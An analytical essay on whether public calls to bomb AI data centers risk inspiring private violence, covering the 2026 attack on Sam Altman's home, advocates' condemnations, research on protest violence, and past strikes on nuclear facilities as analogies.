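Governments ordered the attacks on Amazon's and Yandex's data centers, but some critics of the essays worry more about a reader acting alone. If a well-known writer tells the public that AI will kill everyone, and that a government should be willing to bomb a data center to prevent it, a reader who sees no government acting may decide to carry out an attack.

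Yudkowsky answered a version of this charge on Twitter soon after Time published his essay in 2023. In posts quoted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he wrote that all law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and police may shoot them if they try to escape. He thought writers should admit this so that readers can judge whether a policy is worth the force behind it. But he argued that people who say they oppose violence do not usually mean that they oppose the police. He gave the example of local rules that block new housing, which he dislikes and also considers backed by force. Someone who shot a city councilor for enforcing them, he argued, would still be wrong to call the councilor violent. He added that calling his proposed treaty "violence" blurred this difference and "may even encourage actual terrorism".

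The difference is real, but a reader can understand it and still be tempted to act when the state does not. One participant in the same discussion agreed that Yudkowsky had not advocated violence and thought that peaceful protest generally works better, but wrote that for someone who expects a sudden leap to superintelligence and thinks doom is likely, "violent activity may be rational". This is only one online comment, and its reasoning rests on the danger of AI rather than on the airstrike. Still, it shows that hostile critics did not invent the inference from likely doom to violence.

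In 2026 Yudkowsky put more weight on the practical argument that private violence could not stop AI. He wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the company would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips. He compared an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer, which doesn't help the child however certain the diagnosis is.

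Commenters found this analogy too easy. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but an attacker may believe that an AI executive is helping to cause the race, and that removing one would delay it or frighten the others. Another commenter asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act". Yet another pointed out that Parliament fought Charles I because he was breaking the law, so state force and lawful force are not always the same.

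The argument about replacements answers the first objection fairly well. It also partly answers the second, since an attack that would accomplish nothing is no more useful when the government fails to act. But it doesn't settle whether violence would be right if it worked. When people on Twitter asked Yudkowsky about this, he denied having said it would be and linked to an essay titled "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)".

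### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

According to the FBI affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman before dawn on April 10, 2026, setting fire to a gate. He then allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. One part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", and in another he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example".

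Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that covers firebombs. US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy, according to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Local News Matters reported that state prosecutors added other charges, including two counts of attempted murder.

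He pleaded not guilty. In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police had also been trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and who they thought might be a co-conspirator.

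Moreno-Gama gave fear of extinction as his motive, but the passages that Villalobos quotes don't mention Yudkowsky, a treaty, airstrikes or data centers. The full document may mention them, since Villalobos included only enough to justify an arrest. On Discord, Moreno-Gama used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. He may also have read the Time essay, but he targeted a man and an office, and the essay never suggested that anyone attack either.

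Some of his posts were on a server run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely because they give frightened people something to do, and that the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". That is plausible, but this case is poor evidence either way, because he had found a peaceful group but was apparently not much involved in it.

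### What the advocates said

PauseAI "unequivocally condemns" the attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Yudkowsky wrote that Altman should not have to fear "fire in the night" or anything else beyond the ordinary force of the law.

Yudkowsky's practical argument made some of his allies uneasy. One commenter described the discomfort of expecting to read that terrorism is evil and instead finding a long explanation of why it would fail. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave both reasons but put the moral one first, writing that violence would be immoral "even if it were effective". He also condemned any threat of violence, with "no exceptions". Taken literally, that would rule out threatening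 North Korea with an airstrike, although he was writing about attacks on Altman.

Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of AI. In *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a Washington Post story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he conceded that people can misread "arguments about stakes this high" as a justification for extreme action, and said that preventing this takes constant work.

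Advocates had already had to do some of that work. In 2025 Stop AI, a protest group with a policy of nonviolence, accused one member of assaulting another who had refused him access to the group's funds. The group said his statements renouncing nonviolence had made the victim fear that he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. In *You can't trust violence*, a safety advocate recalls phoning AI companies to warn their security teams when the man disappeared.

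### Other incidents and other grievances

Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's property, and police arrested two people. *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (Axios, 2026) called this a second attack on his home, but *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shooter had been aiming at the home.

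The week before, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who supported a new data center in his district. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. The police shared no details about a suspect or a motive. If the shooter left the note to explain the attack, it closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2023 example of shooting a city councilor over a land-use decision, but nothing connects the attack to superintelligence. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centers in the year to April 2026.

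Residents who fight data centers mostly complain about electricity bills, noise and other disruption. Building the data center in another state would solve their problem, but not Yudkowsky's. Residents also have peaceful ways to win. After its council approved a data center, a town of 12,000 near St. Louis voted out every council member who was up for reelection, Fortune (2026) reported. In the November midterms, voters backed 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict AI data centers, according to Landymore.

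Landymore cites these votes to explain why so many Americans joked about Mohsen Rezaei's threat to bomb AI data centers in the Gulf. People on social media asked him to start with the data center near them, and some posted the coordinates. One joked that he must be planning to run for office in the United States. Landymore attributes the posts mainly to dislike of the construction boom, along with weariness of AI and war. Only one of the jokes he quotes, that Iran was "casually threatening to save humanity", sounds like the extinction argument.

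Presumably few, if any, of these people wanted a missile to land in their neighborhood. But the jokes show that many Americans now find the idea of bombing a data center funny rather than shocking, and most seem to have reached that point out of resentment rather than by reading Yudkowsky. A joke that includes a map reference is also slightly riskier, because its author can't choose who reads it.

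### How much one attack can show

*You can't trust violence* describes the firebombing as the first violent act in the name of AI safety that its author knew of. The attack came just over three years after the Time essay. If such attacks happen at random and at a steady rate, a three-year wait for the first one is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with rates from one attack every 120 years to one every ten months. Even an exact rate would not show how much the essay contributed to it, because nobody can observe the same three years without the essay.

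The case does suggest that fear of extinction can shape whom or what a violent person attacks. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the illness may explain why he became violent and the fear may explain why he chose Altman. But he could have picked up that fear almost anywhere, including from Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. There is no public evidence that the call for airstrikes influenced him. The evidence for such influence would be much better if an attacker quoted the call, or attacked a data center and said he did it because governments had failed to bomb it.

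### Research on rhetoric and violence

Experiments on war crimes and nuclear weapons have found that arguments and politicians' statements can change which government uses of force Americans approve of. Approving of an airstrike in a survey is very different from committing arson. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. He calls this "the slippery slope of violence" and told the Post he would not be surprised by violence over AI. But most people who tolerate violence never commit any, and a rising trend does not show what caused it.

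Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could randomly assign people to read a warning about extinction, the same warning with a call for treaty-enforcement strikes, or an unrelated article, and then ask whether a private attack on an AI company would be justified. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the call for strikes. Researchers would still learn little about the very few people who might carry out an attack.

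Researchers have studied in more detail how violence affects support for a cause. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarized a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues. It combined experiments in which people read news articles about violent or peaceful protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Peaceful protest raised support slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25). The estimated effect of violent protest was −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), so it could slightly lower support, slightly raise it or have no effect.

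These results support Yudkowsky's claim that violence does not help, but not his stronger claim that it damages the cause. Another commenter objected that the experiments don't capture how successful violent groups frighten people out of criticizing them, and that few academics would want to publish a paper finding that violence works. Advocates also cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's research, which found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often. But the campaigns they studied sought independence or regime change, and *You can't trust violence* acknowledges that it is unclear how far the finding applies to a campaign for a narrower policy.

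The same post suggests that movements usually turn violent because someone has violently oppressed them, not because of their ideas. It points out that environmentalists have warned of catastrophe for decades and that the few violent ones have mostly attacked property. But it also mentions the bombing of abortion clinics, whose perpetrators said they were preventing the murder of unborn children. This comparison is more worrying for AI safety because most opponents of abortion are peaceful, yet believing that a particular building was the site of mass killing was enough to lead a few of them to bomb it.

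### Blame and surveillance

Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". He did not say which of their statements he had in mind. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* names Yudkowsky's book and his Time essay. Other opponents cite neither. In the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026), Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI lumps people who fear extinction together with people who object to data centers near their homes, and accuses both of helping China. He never mentions airstrikes. Critics would probably have made their accusations even if the strike passage had been removed, though they would have lost a good quotation.

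Yudkowsky made a more damaging remark in a podcast before the Time essay, when he imagined a future in which the United States and China had signed a treaty that provided for the use of nuclear weapons. He later apologized and said that he had been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse the idea as policy. Critics who say he wanted to nuke data centers are wrong about what he proposed, but the remark makes their mistake more understandable than he acknowledged in his 2026 essay.

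Some of the plainest suggestions that individuals should attack have come from people who reject the extinction argument. *You can't trust violence* gives a typical taunt: "If you really thought AI could kill everyone, you'd be bombing AI companies". The taunt is meant to show that believers are insincere, but an unstable reader who does believe in the danger could take it as a dare. Unlike the Time essay, the taunt mentions neither a government nor a treaty.

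AI companies have begun to treat their opponents as a security problem. In September 2026, Krištopaitytė reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a system to monitor such activists and listed activism as a "global threat". Companies have good reason to look out for people who threaten their staff, especially after the attack on Altman's home, but most activism consists of petitions, marches and votes. Monitoring all of it could make staff less safe, because activists who believe a company is watching them may be slower to warn it about threats. In 2025, the companies learned of a possible threat because a safety advocate trusted them enough to call.

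## What happened after public calls to bomb nuclear facilities?

Nobody has bombed a data center to stop dangerous AI, but governments have attacked nuclear facilities since 1942. People who argue about AI often cite those attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the sabotage of German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs as a precedent for countries that might threaten one another's AI projects. Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor when he defended his *Time* essay. Some nuclear strikes followed years of public argument and others followed none, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the argument contributed.

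### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel had proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites to Iran in 1977. Iran wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Iranian jets hit Osirak within days but did little damage.

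There is little sign that outside writers influenced the Israeli raid. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis, describes a decision made inside the government, which tried to delay Iraq's nuclear program through diplomatic pressure while it planned the attack. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterward that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs, and that "this country and this people would have been lost". Like Yudkowsky, Begin argued that the danger was too great to wait for proof.

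On June 19, all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned Israel's raid. According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, the resolution demanded that Israel refrain from "any such attacks or threats thereof" and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council noted that Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found nothing wrong. Because the demand covered threats, a government that followed MAIM's advice and announced it would sabotage a rival would be doing something the Council once told Israel not to do.

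People still disagree about whether the raid worked. Yudkowsky argued that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) also counts the raid as a success in setting Iraq back. But Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

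The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her evidence that, in the years before the raid, Iraq's program was drifting, political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", and the reactor was poorly suited to making one. After the raid, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. This makes Yudkowsky's claim doubtful, though nobody can rule out that Saddam would have become more determined anyway. Similarly, a government that had left AI to private companies might start its own crash program after someone bombed one of them.

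Writers had less influence on the Osiraq raid than it has had on later writing. *Duck of Minerva*, a political science blog, quotes a passage claiming that the bombing ended Saddam's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out", and that an attack on Iran would therefore be unprecedented only in scale and complexity. The blog contrasts this with "The Osiraq Myth", a 2004 policy brief, which warned that people cite the raid as a success and may use it to justify similar attacks.

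One reader of Yudkowsky's defense thought Israel was right to bomb the reactor but denied that the strike supported Yudkowsky's case. The reader argued that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it, so it could not be a precedent for a treaty that authorizes strikes on countries that have not joined it. Yudkowsky conceded that his proposal was extraordinary.

### A North Korean missile, 2006

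The clearest test of a published call for a strike came in June 2006, when North Korea was fueling a Taepodong, a long-range missile, for a test flight. On June 22, the Washington Post printed *If necessary, strike and destroy North Korean missile*, an op-ed by William Perry and Ashton Carter, who had been defense secretary and an assistant secretary under President Clinton. They urged President George W. Bush to announce that the United States would destroy the missile on its launch pad unless North Korea drained the fuel and returned the missile to its warehouse.

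Under their plan, a submarine would fire a cruise missile with an ordinary explosive warhead at the Taepodong, whose own fuel would do most of the damage. The warning would let technicians get away, but the missile was too bulky to defend. They expected South Korea to oppose the plan vigorously, so the United States would act without using South Korean territory. They thought North Korea might threaten all-out war but would not start one, because its government would not survive.

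A test flight is not an attack, so most lawyers would have called this strike preventive. Perry and Carter more or less agreed, since they defended "intervening before mortal threats to U.S. security can develop". Their threat otherwise met the conditions for deterrence, except that no government was willing to carry it out. Satellites could detect the missile, and North Korea would know exactly which act would bring an attack and could easily avoid it.

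The Bush administration rejected the proposal the same day. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, told a reporter who asked about the op-ed in Budapest, where he was traveling with Bush, "We think diplomacy is the right answer," according to the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Steve Hadley* (2006). Vice President Dick Cheney told CNN that anyone who launches strikes on another country had "better be prepared to not just fire one shot", the Washington Times (2006) reported. A State Department spokesman said Perry was entitled to his opinions as a private citizen.

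Several senators, including the Republican Richard Lugar, also disputed the proposal, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Should Destroy N. Korean Missile — With Diplomacy* (2006). Cheney objected because of what North Korea might do next, not because of the law. Stokes mentions the same restraint when he writes about bombing China.

North Korea tested the missile on July 4, and the test apparently failed. The op-ed may even have made the threat of a strike less believable, because it led senior officials to reject the idea publicly when they could have left North Korea uncertain. This effect was probably small, since North Korea already had little reason to expect an attack.

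Four days later, Carter and Perry repeated their advice in Time, which later printed Yudkowsky's essay. In *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles*, they answered critics who had called a strike too risky by saying it would only be riskier next time. They blamed the administration's caution partly on the war in Iraq.

Perry's career suggests how much an author's position matters. As defense secretary in 1994, he helped the Clinton administration consider a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities, and he later said officials "were prepared to risk a war". The government could have acted on that view but settled for a diplomatic agreement. In 2006 Perry held a similar view as a professor and could only publish it. Carter had the chance to act on his own advice as defense secretary from 2015 to 2017. North Korea tested two nuclear bombs and launched a long-range rocket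 during those years, but the United States did not attack.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after American and Israeli commentators had called for strikes for years. Those calls may not have led to the bombing, since officials had been saying much the same thing. American and Israeli leaders warned about Iran's program for more than three decades, and five American presidents pledged to keep Iran from becoming capable of building a bomb, according to RealClearWorld's *Iran's Dangerous Desperation* (2025).

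Iranian leaders had much better evidence than opinion articles for judging whether an attack was likely. Fuhrmann notes that President Obama did not publicly threaten to bomb Iran, but said that "all options are on the table". Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, went further and said that "none of us can afford to wait much longer". Israel also had the Begin doctrine, its policy of stopping hostile neighbors from acquiring nuclear weapons, which it had applied to Iraq in 1981 and to a Syrian reactor in 2007.

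Some of the outside writing was more cautious than a call to bomb. In March 2025, three months before the strikes, Michael Eisenstadt (2025) examined the "complex calculus" of a preventive attack in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, a paper for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy. He had published a paper with almost the same title in September 2006. Analysis of the pros and cons of bombing Iran was therefore public for nearly 19 years before the United States did it.

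Iran's circumstances explain the timing of the strikes better than published calls for them do. Iran had walked away from negotiations, and its air defenses were "in shambles", according to *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that the IAEA had just reported a 50% increase in Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes the dilemma of a country in Iran's position. Being close to a bomb can deter enemies, who may fear that pressure will make the country finish it, but it can also prompt them to attack first.

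Public calls to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities could still have contributed to the 2025 strike by making the idea familiar, so that nobody had to argue that it was thinkable. But officials could have made it familiar themselves, and they could also read published warnings against it. The Modern War Institute's article on Osirak, for example, applied to Iran what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, that an attack can succeed militarily but leave the attacker less safe in the long run.

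The June campaign lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, but never let inspectors see it, and in November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Early intelligence reports estimated that the bombing had set Iran back several months or, at best, a few years. Outsiders are now more worried about the program, and they know less about it because inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites.

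In November, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Naharnet's fuller text of the article quotes Iran's complaint about "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the president of the United States. The complaint did not mention columnists. It may be an excuse, and Iran had also just been through two rounds of bombing. But it is a bad sign for MAIM, which is meant to let countries use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

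On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held talks that Omani mediators called productive, according to Kelsey Davenport's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (2026). The attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump told Iranians that "the hour of your freedom is at hand". CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* contrasts these attacks with the limited strikes of June 2025. An argument for destroying centrifuges does not explain a war with such broad aims, and the war also led Iran to attack data centers in the Gulf. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* reports that a ceasefire and a June memorandum stopped the heaviest fighting, but that the two sides have traded strikes since and the nuclear dispute is unresolved.

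Some analysts think the 2025 strikes had benefits beyond damaging Iran's program. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) suggests that other countries may now be more afraid to seek a bomb. Doreen Horschig of CSIS argued in Lawfare that the strikes did not set back nonproliferation diplomacy and may have helped it. Eisenstadt's *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (2025) says they could strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb, but also those who preferred to stop just short of one. The inspectors are already absent, but it will take years to find out whether the strikes deterred other countries.

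### When governments attack

Three episodes are too few to show what usually leads a government to attack. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps later wrote the RAND chapter on the dangers of a long race to AGI.

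Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests were very different. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and got the same estimate for past fighting, which was almost three times its standard error. This confirms the calculation, but the cases are still few and unusual.

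Fuhrmann's later survey includes many attacks that never happened:

| Countries | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allies against Germany | 1942–44 | Commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked heavy-water production in Norway; bombing in 1943 delayed it by a few months |
| United States against China | Early 1960s | President Kennedy considered tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, but the United States did not attack |
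| Soviet Union against China | 1969 | Soviet leaders considered a strike during a border crisis, although China already had nuclear weapons |
| Soviet Union against South Africa | 1970s | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| India against Pakistan | 1982–87 | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off at the last minute |
| Israel against Syria | 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor that was not yet operating |

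This history includes little published advocacy for strikes. Fuhrmann mentions that some American elites called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, which the United States did not carry out.

If fear of the target matters most, an essay is more likely to lead to a strike by convincing leaders that a rival's AI is deadly than by convincing them that other countries will forgive the attack. The United States and China also fit the pattern closely, since they fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is an autocracy. But both have nuclear weapons, and the 2010 study covers only targets that did not.

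The finding about condemnation is harder to accept because some of Fuhrmann's own cases are evidence against it. India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". When Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor, he thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. The United States decided against striking China and North Korea partly because it expected the consequences to be too severe. The study counts serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks, so it may miss what stopped a government at the last step. The prospect of condemnation may not keep a frightened government from planning a strike, but may still affect whether it gives the order.

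Fuhrmann also points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, and neither was close to a bomb. Iran had many facilities, so he thought a strike there was much less likely to succeed. A government is therefore most likely to succeed when it attacks early, which is also when it has the weakest case that the danger is imminent. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb a GPU cluster under construction has the same problem.

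### Agreements to protect nuclear sites

Governments have tried to strengthen the rule against such attacks. Article 56 of the 1977 Protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if the attack could release radiation and kill many civilians. In 1985, IAEA members declared that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or threat against one, violates the principles of the UN Charter. This added little protection in practice. During its war with Iran, Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished power plant at Bushehr despite an IAEA resolution that Iran had backed. The declaration also covers only peaceful facilities, and an attacker will usually say that its target is not peaceful.

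On the last day of 1988, Prime Ministers Rajiv Gandhi of India and Benazir Bhutto of Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Only a year or two earlier, Gandhi had been trying to arrange the destruction of Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The agreement took effect in 1991, and since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January 1, even after they fought at Kargil in 1999. Neither can inspect the other's sites, so a secret plant could be missing from the list. But both have nuclear sites that could be attacked if the agreement fails, which gives each a reason to keep it.

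Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects is similar to the India–Pakistan agreement. MAIM's supporters would object that such a promise protects a reckless project along with the harmless ones. The India–Pakistan agreement did protect Kahuta, where Pakistan was enriching uranium for its bomb.

Elsewhere the rule against bombing nuclear facilities looks weaker than it did in 1981. Few leaders condemned Israel for bombing Syria's reactor in 2007. The United States, which had voted for Resolution 487 condemning the Osirak raid, joined the bombing of Iran in 2025 and could have vetoed any similar resolution. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Francois Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain and France, which had also voted for Resolution 487, joined the United States and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling"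 inspectors. The reactions differ partly because Iraq had satisfied its inspectors in 1981 and Iran has not. The change may therefore be due as much to Iran's record with inspectors as to a weaker rule, and there is no good way to tell how much writers contributed to it.

### Reactors and data centers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology. Scholars can draw warnings and ideas from nuclear history even if the resemblance is loose, but copying a nuclear policy directly, such as bombing data centers because Israel bombed reactors, requires a much closer resemblance.

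Detection is the weakest point in the comparison. Iskander Rehman, in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, recalls that in 1949 American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters. Some American officials still did not believe the test had happened. He expects no equivalent evidence when someone builds a superintelligence, and thinks people may take some time to realize they have one. Even nuclear facilities can be hard to find. Some of Iraq's survived the 1991 Gulf War because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

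Nuclear inspectors can also measure how much enriched uranium a country has and its level of enrichment, and governments broadly agree on how to interpret the results. No such measurement exists for AI, since a count of chips leaves out the quality of the algorithms. The Security Council could cite the IAEA's findings when it condemned the Osirak raid, but it would have no inspectors to consult if one country bombed another's data center.

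Ownership also differs, though only partly. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs worked for governments, while private companies lead AI development and may know things about it that their own governments do not. Rehman adds that published models and methods let others build on a leader's work. An attacker who destroyed one company's site could leave a competitor with the same knowledge untouched. The site might also belong to a company from a third country, as Amazon's data centers in the UAE do. But strikes on nuclear facilities have affected foreign businesses before. Osirak was a civilian reactor with French workers, and West Germany was helping to build Bushehr.

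After losing its reactor, Iraq took a decade to approach a bomb by another route, but a data center is quicker to replace. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* notes that new transformers and cooling equipment can take months to arrive, but a developer with a saved copy of its model can resume training on any large cluster it can rent. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a nuclear program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Strikes on data centers could have the same effect if developers dispersed their training.

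Data centers are more tempting targets than nuclear reactors because destroying one would not release radiation. Destroying a working reactor can spread radiation over a wide area, which is the reason for Article 56. An attacker could choose an hour when few people were at the data center, as Carter and Perry wanted to do at the North Korean launch pad, and convince itself that the strike would do almost no harm.
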